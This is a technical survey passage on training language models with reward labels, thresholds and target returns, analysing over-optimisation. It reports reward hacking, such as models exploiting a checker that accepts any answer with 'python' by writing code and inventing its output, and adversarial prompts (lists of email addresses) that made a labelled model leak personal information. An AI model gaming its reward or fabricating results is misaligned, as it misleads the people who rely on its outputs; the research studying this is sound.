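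As they note, a bounded reward function prevents this failure when training maximises average reward. Bounding doesn't help a method that ranks texts, because squeezing every score into the range from 0 to 1 leaves the order unchanged. Ranking does limit the influence of a single text, since a text with an enormous score takes up only one place in the top bin, whereas its score could dominate an average.

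### What relative labels add to the problem

The top bin is always full, even when the texts in the pool no longer differ in quality. The reward model's error alone then decides which texts are "best". With K = 5, persistent error of variance 1 and no differences in quality, the first selection raises measured reward by 1.40 without improving true quality. If the pool is replaced, the model still moves another 1.61 nats away from the base model in every round.

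The labels also don't show how high the raw scores are. If average measured reward jumps between rounds because the model has found an exploit, the mix of labels in the training data doesn't change. A developer has to log the raw scores to notice the jump, and needs some independent measure of quality to tell an exploit from real progress.

### Scores from an old reward model

The scores stored in Quark's pool become a problem if the reward model changes, as the Perspective API did between the two toxicity experiments. Reward models fitted to comparisons have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues recentred each of theirs to give the initial model an average score of 0. Without such a step, scores from two versions can't be ranked together.

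Suppose half of the pool has scores from the old version of the reward model, and the other half has scores from a new version that adds one standard deviation to every score. The two halves are equally good. With K = 5, about 82% of the top bin then comes from the half with new scores. If the new version subtracts one standard deviation instead, about 82% comes from the half with old scores.

Recentring corrects a constant shift, but a developer usually retrains a reward model to change its ranking. If the old version overrated apologies and the new one doesn't, the apologies already in the pool keep their inflated scores. They can stay in the top bin and keep training the model to apologise, while the stricter version scores new texts. The developer can fix this by rescoring every stored text before the next sort. This takes one reward model pass per text and no new sampling, but after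 many rounds a pool like Quark's could hold over a million texts.

Storing scores also preserves noise that would otherwise change with each scoring, so a text that gets a high score by luck keeps it in every later ranking. Scoring the pool again removes this advantage, and averaging the old and new scores also reduces the noise, provided both come from the same version of the reward model.

### Evidence on over-optimisation

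Over-optimisation means that true quality falls, or stops rising, while measured reward continues to climb. To measure it without constant human ratings, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They used this model to label which text in each pair was better, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against the smaller reward models and used the large reward model's score as the measure of true quality.

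They used PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted true quality as

- d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling,
- d · (α − β · ln d) for PPO,

where α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the result, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It didn't give better quality at the same divergence.

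The best-of-n results apply fairly directly to conditioning on a top-quantile label. Best-of-n sampling draws from a mixture of top shares, some stricter than others, and the mixture gets stricter as n grows. If true quality rose with every increase in the cut-off, it would also rise with every increase in n. So if quality declines under best-of-n, it would also decline at some point as the cut-off for an exactly fitted top label rises. The PPO curve doesn't support the same inference. Gao and colleagues also found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL distances measured for one method can't be applied to the other.

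A newer result relates the useful amount of selection to the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model true quality as normal and independent across replies, with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( D, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where D is the KL divergence from the base model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The bound applies to any way of using the comparisons, including labels. Beyond the point where D equals the logarithm, further selection can't raise it.

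The test of the square-root pattern used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard and smaller ones of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The data covered 1,000 prompts and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. If comparisons for one prompt gave no information about the others, p would be 1/1,000 and the limit would be 6.4 nats. A loop with K = 5 and a replaced pool reaches that limit in about four selections. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, the limit would be 13.3 nats, or about eight selections. These figures are rough, since real replies are not independent and one value of p does not fully describe them.

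Checkers that give only 0 or 1 produce a different pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect checker for decimal arithmetic and trained two models with a variant of GRPO. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off too low, and when it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. Models that wrote "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while models that wrote "python" produced code and then made up its output.

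The initial error rate predicted the results poorly. When the checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one, accuracy leveled off. Accepting only those on one side halved the range of accepted wrong answers but gave worse results, apparently because it taught the model to overshoot or undershoot. Using the perfect checker at one step in ten largely removed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step.

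Exact conditioning would not collapse in this way. Suppose 20% of the base model's answers are correct and another 1% are wrong but contain the accepted word. Conditioning on the top label then produces correct answers 20 times out of 21, or about 95% of the time. Accuracy stays at that level in later rounds because all the accepted answers tie at the maximum reward. But a habit like this may be easier to learn than arithmetic, so a real model may reproduce it too often. If imperfect fitting doubled the odds of the habit relative to a correct answer in each round, only about 2% of answers would be correct after ten rounds. Results from GRPO therefore show which errors are dangerous, but they don't predict how fast a labelled loop would go wrong.

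### Refreshing the reward model with new comparisons

A developer can collect new human preferences on the model's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with PPO over four rounds and repeated most runs with eight random seeds. The language model had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences in place of people, and each round added preferences for 1,000 instructions.

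Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvements shrank after the third round. In the first round, true quality fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergence. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size.

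Aouad and colleagues' bound is consistent with this success. It assumes that the choice of which replies to compare doesn't depend on their quality. That assumption fails when the replies come from a model that earlier comparisons have improved. New comparisons then add information about the texts to be ranked next.

Restarting the language model from its original checkpoint each round was the most reliable choice. Over-optimised models that continued from the previous round did not recover, and their average true quality stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Quark continues training the same parameters, so a better reward model might not undo what it learned from earlier labels. However, Quark also trains on old texts, which PPO doesn't, and re-scoring them would move exploits into lower bins. We can't tell from Wolf and colleagues' experiment whether that would be enough.

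### Autofocused oracles

New labels are expensive. Fannjiang and Listgarten instead retrain the reward model on its original data, a method they call autofocusing. ("Oracle" is their word for the reward model.) A model with limited capacity can't be accurate everywhere, so they make it concentrate on the region that the search has reached. In each round, every labelled example x gets the weight

p_t(x) / p_0(x),

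where p_t is the current sampling distribution and p_0 is the distribution of the training data. CbAS uses the inverse ratio to pull the generator back towards p_0, whereas autofocusing moves the reward model towards the generator.

Fannjiang and Listgarten also bound the remaining error. If the retrained model's predictions differ from the true distribution of outcomes by an average KL divergence of at most ε over the current samples, its estimate of the chance of success is off by at most √(ε/2) on average. They note that it isn't clear how to measure this divergence in practice, because doing so requires knowing the true distribution.

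The superconductor experiment tested each search method with and without autofocusing. The table adds the cross-entropy method and reward-weighted regression, which weights samples by a function of their scores. Each cell lists the figure for the fixed predictor first. All differences are statistically significant over ten trials.

| Method | Median true temperature (K) | Highest true temperature (K) | Predictor's error (K) |
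| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CbAS | 51.5 → 76.4 | 103.8 → 119.8 | 17.2 → 12.9 |
| Feedback | 49.2 → 64.2 | 100.6 → 111.6 | 17.5 → 11.1 |
| DbAS | 57.0 → 78.9 | 98.4 → 111.6 | 29.6 → 24.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 34.5 → 67.0 | 55.8 → 98.0 | 148.3 → 29.4 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 43.4 → 71.4 | 102.0 → 114.0 | 7.4 → 12.7 |

Every method found better materials. In reward-weighted regression, the predictor's error grew even as the results improved. A small error on the final samples isn't enough to show that a search went well, since the error can also be small when the search stays close to the predictor's training data.

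Reweighting the labelled texts adds no information about texts unlike any of them. If an exactly fitted model produces only texts above the cut-off, reweighting gives zero weight to the labelled base-model samples below it and equal weight to the rest. The effective sample size is then the number of labelled texts times the tail share. With 100,000 labelled texts and a tail share of 0.0016, only 160 are left to train on.

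Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to language models trained with PPO. They alternate between training the language model and retraining the reward model on the original comparisons, reweighted each time. For a 1-billion-parameter summarization model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with three such stages. A larger reward model judged the summaries, and the win rates are averages over three seeds.

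It is less clear that the weights caused the gain. To keep them stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of e^100 into 1.11, so most comparisons counted almost equally. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous stage's model instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Most of the improvement in that comparison came from letting the language model move further while still using the original reward model.

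## Labels with a fixed standard

Korbak and colleagues use a "good" token as a label with a fixed threshold, τ. When a model repeatedly trains on its own samples, whether the standard is fixed or relative determines whether selection ever stops.

### Conditioning twice on the same event

Suppose a share q of the base model's samples scores at least τ. If the fit is exact, the trained model responds to "good" with only those texts, each with probability p_0(y)/q. Every sample in the next round then scores at least τ, so P(good | x, y) is 1 for every text the model writes, and P(good | x) is also 1. By Bayes' formula, conditioning on "good" again leaves the distribution unchanged. The KL divergence from p_0 reaches ln(1/q) after one round and stays there.

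A relative label has no such stopping point, because "the top fifth of the current samples" is a different event in every round. With K = 5 and a pool that is replaced each round, the model keeps moving 1.61 nats per round until the cut-off reaches the maximum reward.

With a fixed threshold, it also doesn't matter whether the developer keeps old samples, because the "good" texts in the pool have the same distribution whether the base model or the trained model wrote them. With relative labels, that choice made the difference between 8.5 and 25.8 nats after fifteen rounds.

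This argument holds only if a text gets the same score every time. If the reward model adds fresh noise each time it scores a text, one that passed once can fail later, and each round selects a little further, as with the checker that reversed 40% of its verdicts. Finite sampling also continues to remove variety at random.

The resting point limits how much the loop can exploit errors in the reward model. If one base sample in 625 reaches τ, a model that fits its data exactly never moves more than 6.4 nats from p_0. But the developer has to choose a sensible τ in advance. A threshold that is too high does the same harm as a relative label whose cut-off has risen to the same point, since both select the same texts.

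### Too few passes, then too many

If the threshold for "good" is one in 625, the first round has almost no "good" texts to learn from. A thousand base samples contain 1.6 on average, and a batch of 512, the size AlpacaFarm used, contains none 44% of the time. Collecting 200 takes about 125,000 samples. With a relative label, K = 5 and a pool that is replaced each round, four pools of 1,000 yield 200 texts above the same level, provided the model fits each top bin well enough to generate the next pool.

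Once the model has improved enough that 99% of samples pass, conditioning on "good" moves it by only ln(1/0.99), or 0.01 nats. A text that barely reaches τ gets the same label as one far above it, so the label can't help the model improve further.

*R3S* (2026), a method for training models to reason in several languages, reports how the share of problems passing a fixed threshold rose during training. A mathematics problem enters translation training once the model's average accuracy on the English version reaches a set level. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the share of problems that qualified rose from about 48% to just over 90% within about 100 training steps. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 59% to about 85%. This rise is helpful because the threshold selects problems, so more training material becomes available. If the threshold were used to label outputs instead, the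 same rise would make the label less useful, because most outputs would receive it.

The threshold τ is fixed only in measured reward, so the share of samples that pass it can change when the reward model is retrained. Suppose base rewards are normally distributed and τ is 2.95 standard deviations above the mean, which one sample in 625 exceeds. If the retrained model adds one standard deviation to every score, one base sample in 39 passes. If it subtracts one, about one in 26,000 passes. Neither shift would change a ranking, as long as the developer rescored the whole pool.

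### Good and bad tokens

Korbak and colleagues used a fixed threshold on text written by people. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, with a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence or line of code. This worked much better than labelling whole documents. Besides toxicity and Python style, they tried to stop models from writing personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, where the reward was minus the number of such items per character.

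They chose the thresholds by trial. For each task, they trained models at several thresholds and compared how much unwanted content the models wrote and how far their output was from GPT-3's, a rough measure of general ability. The toxicity threshold was 0.00056, apparently a probability, so a sentence that the classifier rated 0.1% likely to be toxic counted as bad. For the other two tasks the threshold was zero, so a single detected violation was enough for a bad label.

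Their experiment had no loop, so a threshold and a quantile were interchangeable. Any quantile of a fixed collection of texts is a fixed score. They set the threshold for their comparison method, which discarded bad documents, at a percentile of the documents' rewards. The two kinds of standard differ only when the model's own samples enter the ranking.

Korbak and colleagues compared the labels with four other ways of using the scores. Only the labels gave one of the best available trade-offs between clean output and general ability on all three tasks. Discarding bad documents produced fewer style violations but reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the tasks. But models trained with the labels solved fewer programming problems than ordinarily trained ones. Introducing the labels earlier improved the final score for personal information, which was 0.0013 when the labels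 were present throughout training, 0.0018 when they covered only the second half and 0.0023 when they covered only about the last tenth.

Prompts written to provoke bad output, which another language model searched for over ten rounds, could still defeat the "good" token. The most effective one listed for the toxicity task got replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the labelled one. For personal information, the worst prompts were more effective against the labelled model (0.058) than against the ordinary one (0.036), although the labelled model leaked less on average. These prompts were lists of five email addresses. With a threshold of zero, no "good" training sentence contained an address that the detector could find, so the model had never seen the token with such a prompt. Even a perfect fit to the training data would not determine its reply, and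 in practice it continued the list.

Later work also labelled pretraining data. In 2023, Google used control tokens on a fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining data, which Korbak and colleagues say worked well for toxicity. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) marked harmful text with a tag and included some tagged replies in the later instruction training so that the model would keep interpreting the tag correctly. Evidently, even a label with a fixed definition can lose its meaning for the model if later training never uses it. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) inserts safety tags and short reflections between segments of the pretraining text. The model learns to assess safety as it writes, so the method works with ordinary sampling, without a special request.

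### Raising the threshold on a schedule

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) raise the threshold, but on a schedule that the developer sets. They applied the method to machine translation. In a "Grow" step, the model writes many translations of each source sentence, a reward model scores them, and they are combined with the original training data. In the "Improve" steps, the model then trains only on translations that score above a threshold. ReST discards the others and uses no labels.

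Rewards were scaled from 0 to 1, and the thresholds came from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Even the lowest threshold was above the collection's average reward. Each step trained the previous step's model further, at a lower learning rate. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so this schedule reuses one collection for several rounds of training.

If the model fit each filtered dataset exactly, the intermediate thresholds would add nothing. Every translation that scores above 0.99 also scores above 0.7, so conditioning on the whole sequence of thresholds gives the same result as conditioning on 0.99 alone. In practice, the fit is inexact, and the intermediate thresholds help. Few translations pass the highest threshold, and language models quickly overfit to small datasets, so training first on the larger sets at lower thresholds brings the model closer to the target distribution.

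The results on a German–English dataset show how inexact the fit was. Rewards in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Original data only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps after the second | 83.1 |
| PPO | 71.6 |

An exactly fitted model would have averaged more than 90 after four Improve steps, at least on sentences that had a passing translation. The actual model averaged 77.8, well below the level at which it would stop improving, so the second Grow step could still help. That step also doubled the number of samples, from 16 million to 32 million.

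Human raters preferred every version of ReST to the model trained on the original data, but they ranked the versions differently than the reward model did. They gave the highest scores to a version with a single Grow step, even though a second Grow step raised the measured reward further. A fixed schedule therefore didn't prevent over-optimisation. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on fresh human ratings between Grow steps. This could correct some of its errors, but it would also change what a score of 0.9 means.

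The ReST paper describes RAFT, a method from the same year, as a special case of ReST with one Improve step per Grow step and a threshold at a fixed quantile of the current samples' rewards. RAFT's standard is therefore relative to the current samples. ReST's thresholds also depend on the current samples when they are set, since the lowest must exceed the samples' average reward, but they don't move automatically when the samples improve.

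A threshold schedule has no effect when rewards are only 0 or 1 because, as *Beyond Human Data* (2023) points out, every threshold between the two selects the same answers. Its version of ReST keeps only correct answers and restarts training from the base model each round to limit overfitting and drift. Later rounds can still help by finding correct answers to problems that earlier samples missed.

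### A stricter cut on a success classifier

A threshold can also compensate for a reward model that passes too many attempts. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and drawing a circle. Because real attempts are slow, they also used a learned video model to generate imagined ones. A 4-billion-parameter vision-language model classified each imagined attempt as a success or failure from 16 frames. They then trained the robot's policy on the real and imagined successes.

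When the vision-language model answered only yes or no, it accepted too many failures. On 40 attempts that the researchers labelled by hand, it accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures. These errors matter most for hard tasks, where most attempts fail. The starting policy drew a proper circle 22% of the time, and at those error rates only about 30% of the accepted drawings would have been real successes. Guo and colleagues therefore accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which they report substantially reduced false positives. A stricter cut usually rejects more real successes too, but imagined attempts are easy to replace. The researchers generated 500 per task in each round, compared with 50 real ones.

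Average success rose from 46.0% to 74.4% after one round and 86.8% after two. Training on real successes alone raised it to 64.8% and 75.2%. The comparison shows the value of adding the imagined attempts, but not the separate effect of the 0.8 cut, since no run used them without it. The vision-language model was fine-tuned only on real attempts from the first round, so the cut applied to the same classifier in both rounds.

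### Quantiles against a frozen model

One threshold for all prompts has the same weakness as ranking across prompts, since it is much stricter on some prompts than on others. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* introduces a method, QRPO, that avoids this problem by ranking each reply against samples from a frozen reference model, usually the model that training starts from:

1. Before training, the reference model writes between 1 and 20 replies to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
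2. The quantile of a training reply is the share of those reference scores that are no higher than its own.
3. Training uses this quantile in place of the raw score.

Suppose the reference replies to a prompt score 2, 5, 6 and 9. A new reply that scores 6.5 then has a quantile of 0.75, and it keeps that value however much the model improves. Each prompt has its own fixed thresholds in measured reward. Reaching 0.75 on this prompt always requires a score of at least 6, while another prompt might require 14.

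QRPO uses the quantile as a numerical reward, without a label. The goal is a high average quantile minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The best possible policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by e^(quantile/β) and divides by a normalising constant Z. For most rewards, Z is an average over all possible replies that nobody can compute. But the quantiles of the reference model's own replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whenever the reward is continuous, so

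Z = β · (e^(1/β) − 1)

for every prompt. QRPO can therefore calculate how much more or less probable each reply should become, and it trains the model to match that figure by least squares. At the start, a reply's probability rises only if its quantile exceeds β · ln Z. The last column of the table, the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference model, follows from the same formula and is close to −1 − ln β.

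| β | Quantile above which probability rises | Share of reference replies above it | Final divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 23% | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 5% | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1% | 5.9 |

Like a fixed threshold, this gives training a policy to converge to. Unlike a single threshold, it also distinguishes between good replies. At β = 0.1, the ratio of a reply's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model is about 2.5 times as high at the 99th percentile as at the 90th.

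The experiments compared QRPO with three methods that learn from pairs of replies, with 225 models trained for each method. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, QRPO won 50.6% and 49.8% of length-adjusted comparisons on a chat benchmark, depending on the training data. The best rival, SimPO, won 49.2% and 47.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, QRPO was about level with the best rival. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, QRPO averaged 32.7%, against 30.2% for DPO, the best rival, and 20.9% for the starting model. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions only, which amounts to a fixed threshold without labels, scored 18.8%. QRPO is competitive on this evidence, but its lead is mostly small, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of freezing the reference.

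Performance improved steadily with more reference replies when the training replies came from the reference model itself, but one to three were enough when the training replies came from a stronger model. With one reference reply, a quantile can only be 0 or 1, so the quantile shows only whether the training reply did at least as well as one random sample. With three, at any β in the table, only a reply that at least matches all three becomes more probable. The percentages in the table therefore describe the ideal method better than they describe the winning runs.

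Coarse quantiles become a bigger problem as the model improves. Any reply that outscores all 20 reference samples has a quantile of exactly 1, so QRPO can't distinguish between such replies. A reply from the reference model has about a 5% chance of outscoring all 20. The chance is 33% for the best policy at β = 0.1, 83% for the best policy at β = 0.01, and at least 97% for a model that writes only texts above the one-in-625 level. Ranking that last model's replies against each other would take thousands of reference samples per prompt.

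*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* says the quantiles become "less informative" in this situation and proposes updating the reference model between rounds. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) likewise recalibrates its thresholds for how many answers to sample per problem on the current model, because a frozen model would leave them stagnant. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* also proves that N rounds at β, each starting from the previous round's best policy, give the same result as one round at β/N. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 would end 3.6 nats from the original model.

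That proof uses the same reward function in every round. If the developer also recomputes the quantiles against each new reference model, which restores their resolution, the reward function changes every round. Under exact fit, each further round at β = 0.1 then adds about 2.3 nats, as much as a relative label with K = 10 adds when the pool is replaced. After ten rounds, the model is about 22 nats from the original.

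## Conditioning on a target return

A developer can put the score itself in the model's input, instead of sorting scores into labelled groups, and later ask for a particular number. This approach comes from return-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the number is usually the return, the sum of rewards over an episode. When a language model writes one reply and gets one score, that score is the only reward in the episode, so the return is the measured reward.

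### What goes in and what to ask for

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the next action in a fixed collection of recorded episodes. Its inputs include the current state, the return-to-go (the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode), and the states, returns-to-go and actions from a few dozen earlier steps. At test time the future rewards aren't known yet, so the user supplies a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 10, the return-to-go input for the second action is 90.

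Three related methods also collect new episodes. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) gives the model a command made up of the return still wanted and the number of steps left. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) tests one version that conditions on the return and another that conditions on the advantage. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) starts from a trained Decision Transformer and continues training it on episodes it collects.

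| Method | Episodes in the training set | Target for new episodes | Target at test time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision Transformer | A fixed collection | None collected | Chosen by the user, such as an expert's return |
| Upside-down reinforcement learning | The best so far | Random, from the mean return of the top episodes to one standard deviation above it | The mean return of the top episodes |
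| Reward-Conditioned Policies | The most recent | Drawn from a normal distribution that is updated from the stored episodes | That distribution's mean plus one standard deviation |
| Online Decision Transformer | The most recent, starting with the best of the fixed collection | Twice an expert's return | An expert's return, in the main test of targets |

In all three loops, each new episode is labeled with the return it achieved, regardless of the return requested. If an agent is asked for a return of 200 and achieves 150, the episode is still a correct example of how to achieve 150. When Zheng and colleagues used the requested return as the label instead, training soon stalled at a poor level of performance.

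A network can also learn to ignore the target return. Srivastava and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they appended it to the state, and Kumar and colleagues found that this design worked clearly worse than multiplying the network's internal values by it.

On nine sets of recorded robot-locomotion data, where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 47.7 for imitating all the data and 63.9 for CQL, a conventional reinforcement learning method. Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the top tenth of the data, without a target return in the input. Across eight datasets, this averaged 56.7 and the Decision Transformer averaged 54.9. (The paper gives 56.1 for the latter, which doesn't match its individual scores.) Conditioning on a target return therefore did no better than imitating the top tenth when data was plentiful, but it did much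 better when data was scarce. On the video game Breakout, with 1% of the available recordings, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, compared with 138.9 for imitating everything and 28.5 for imitating the top tenth. Quark's low bins seemed to help in the same way, by giving the model more to learn from.

The transformer itself may not matter much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a small ordinary network conditioned on the return matches the Decision Transformer on most of the locomotion tasks.

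### Numbers and ranks compared

In the twenty-reply example, the reply that scored 71 lost its "best" label in the second ranking. With scores as labels, its label is 71 in both rounds, and under exact fit a request for 71 returns it both times.

This holds for larger pools too, as long as a text always gets the same score. As with a fixed threshold, adding the model's own samples to the pool changes how many replies score 71 but not the proportions of different replies among them. Old data therefore need no new labels, and the model doesn't have to unlearn old meanings, whereas it does with Quark's tokens.

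But nothing in this scheme raises the target return. Repeated requests for 71 will keep producing 71, so someone has to choose a higher target to make progress.

Upside-down reinforcement learning chooses its next target returns from the range between the mean return of the best stored episodes and one standard deviation above it. Suppose the four best episodes so far returned 180, 200, 210 and 230. Their mean is 205 and their standard deviation is 18, so the next targets lie between 205 and 223. If two new episodes return 215 and 220, the best four become 210, 215, 220 and 230, and the targets move up to between 219 and 226. The shifting pool still has an effect, but it changes the requested return instead of the labels, so the episode that returned 210 remains an example of how to earn 210.

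All the targets in this example are below 230, the best return so far, so an agent that always hit its target exactly would never set a new record in these two rounds. Srivastava and colleagues rely on chance variation and the network's ability to generalise to produce better episodes, and they warn that poorly chosen targets can stall learning.

In Reward-Conditioned Policies, Kumar and colleagues derive an ideal rule for updating the targets, which multiplies the probability of each target return Z by e^(Z/β). A smaller β raises the targets faster. If returns are normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and β is 40, the average target becomes 110. In a deterministic environment with exact fit, a loop that trained only on the latest episodes would reach a distribution proportional to p_0 · e^(tZ/β) after t rounds, where p_0 is the initial distribution. Ferbach and colleagues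 found the same form for models that retrain on the outputs users pick. In Kumar and colleagues' method, all the selection comes from the choice of target, and the supervised training only makes the targets reachable. The return-conditioned version worked well on just one of four benchmark tasks, landing a simulated spacecraft, and did substantially worse than the advantage version on all four.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the target has to change. In a simulated hopping task, they compared a fixed target of 7,200, twice an expert's return, with a target set at a percentile of the returns in the stored episodes. The fixed target performed better, and higher percentiles did better than lower ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because low targets led to shorter episodes and so to less data. Still, a fixed target far above any return in the data can evidently work as an instruction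 to get as high a return as possible, provided that the network responds to it that way.

Such a request makes the target less informative. Before online training, the hopping agent's return rose with the target over most of the range. Afterwards, the low-return episodes had left the stored set, and nearly every target produced about the same high return. So although an old episode's label never goes out of date, the model can lose the link between that label and the behavior that earned it if such episodes disappear from training. Srivastava and colleagues also discard weak episodes, but one of their trained agents in the spacecraft task still followed targets closely, with a correlation of about 0.98 between requested and obtained returns. Some of their other agents could no longer produce very low returns on request.

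*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as a family of policies, one for each target return. By that standard, the fine-tuned hopping agent had little more than one policy left.

A number is also a narrower label than a bin. In the ten-reply example, a request for "best" put the model 1.61 nats from the uniform distribution. A request for 71 allows only one reply and puts it 2.30 nats away. When scores are continuous, almost every example has its own label, so the model has to learn from examples with similar numbers. The Decision Transformer makes this easier by passing the number through a linear map, so 70 and 71 start out as nearly the same input, whereas Quark's tokens r_4 and r_5 start out unrelated. The linear map also lets a user ask for a number that is not in the data, while a model with five bins has no token above r_5.

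### Asking for more than the data contain

If no episode achieved the requested return, the exact-fit formula divides by zero, as it did for the insult that had no top-labelled replies. The model's behaviour then depends on how the network generalises. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) says that users of the Decision Transformer nevertheless generally set the first target above the highest theoretically possible return.

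Studies report different effects from setting a very high target return. In one Atari game, Seaquest, Chen and colleagues asked for a higher return than that of the best recorded episode and got it. In Zheng and colleagues' hopping task, the return before online training levelled off as the target grew. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance rose with the target up to about the maximum return in the data, but could drop sharply beyond that. It attributes the difference to the quality of the data and the design of the network. A developer who can't test the agent therefore has no good way to tell whether a very high target will help or hurt.

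Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned training can't in general outperform its data by joining the good beginning of one episode to the good ending of another, even with unlimited data. In their example, episodes from one starting point always end with the wrong action, while episodes from another end with the right one. Conditioning on whole-episode returns fails to combine the two. They also construct a deterministic task in which the only useful targets are so rare that the number of episodes needed grows like 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps, or ten billion episodes at 20 steps.

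Collecting new episodes can help, but the gap between the target and the agent's real ability still causes trouble. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, show theoretically that targets far from the expected return hamper online training. Adding updates from TD3, a standard reinforcement learning method, improved their results, especially when the original data had low returns. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) explains why these updates help. To improve, an agent needs to know how the return changes when its action changes, but supervised training on labelled episodes fits the reverse relation, from a return to the actions that went with it.

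A top-bin label mostly avoids the problem because the top bin usually contains examples for each prompt. If the pool is ranked across prompts, though, hard prompts may have no examples there. Target scores have the same weakness, since a target of 0.9 is easy to reach for the gardening question and out of reach for the insult.

### Mistaking luck for skill

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe option that always returns 60 and a gamble that returns 100 one time in five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 20. The recorded agent picked each half the time, so 50% of its episodes returned 60, 10% returned 100 and 40% returned 0. The table shows how a model fitted exactly to these episodes acts when conditioned on a target return.

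| Request | Chance of gambling | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 40 |
| A return of 60 | 0% | 60 |
| A return of 100 | 100% | 20 |
| Top bin, K = 2 | 20% | 52 |
| Top bin, K = 5 | 50% | 40 |
| Top bin, K = 10 | 100% | 20 |

Every episode that returned 100 was a gamble, so a model conditioned on a return of 100 always gambles. It can copy the choice that came before the win but can't control whether the gamble succeeds, and its average return is half of what it would be without a target.

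Top-bin labels have the same flaw, and whether repetition fixes it depends on K. If the pool is replaced each round, the share of gambles is multiplied by K/5 until it reaches 100%. With K = 2, it falls from 50% to 20%, 8% and 3%. With K = 5, it never changes. With any larger K, it rises to 100%, and the agent ends up with an average of 20. More generally, if a gamble wins with probability w and its wins beat everything else, its share grows whenever K is larger than 1/w, so stricter selection favours long shots more.

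Brandfonbrener and colleagues give conditions under which a target return works in spite of some randomness. Let each episode have H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and suppose that

- from every starting state, at least a share α of the training episodes achieve exactly the target return,
- each action in each state has one usual outcome, and anything else happens with probability at most ε,
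- the program lowers the target by each reward it receives.

With unlimited data, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

For H = 10, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the bound is 1.2. If only one episode in a hundred achieves the target, the bound rises to 10.2, which exceeds the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. High targets are rarely achieved, almost by definition, so luck affects them most. If nothing is random except the starting state, the bound is zero, and an agent conditioned on the best achievable return from each starting state behaves optimally. For a language model, the starting state is the prompt, so the right target can differ from prompt to prompt.

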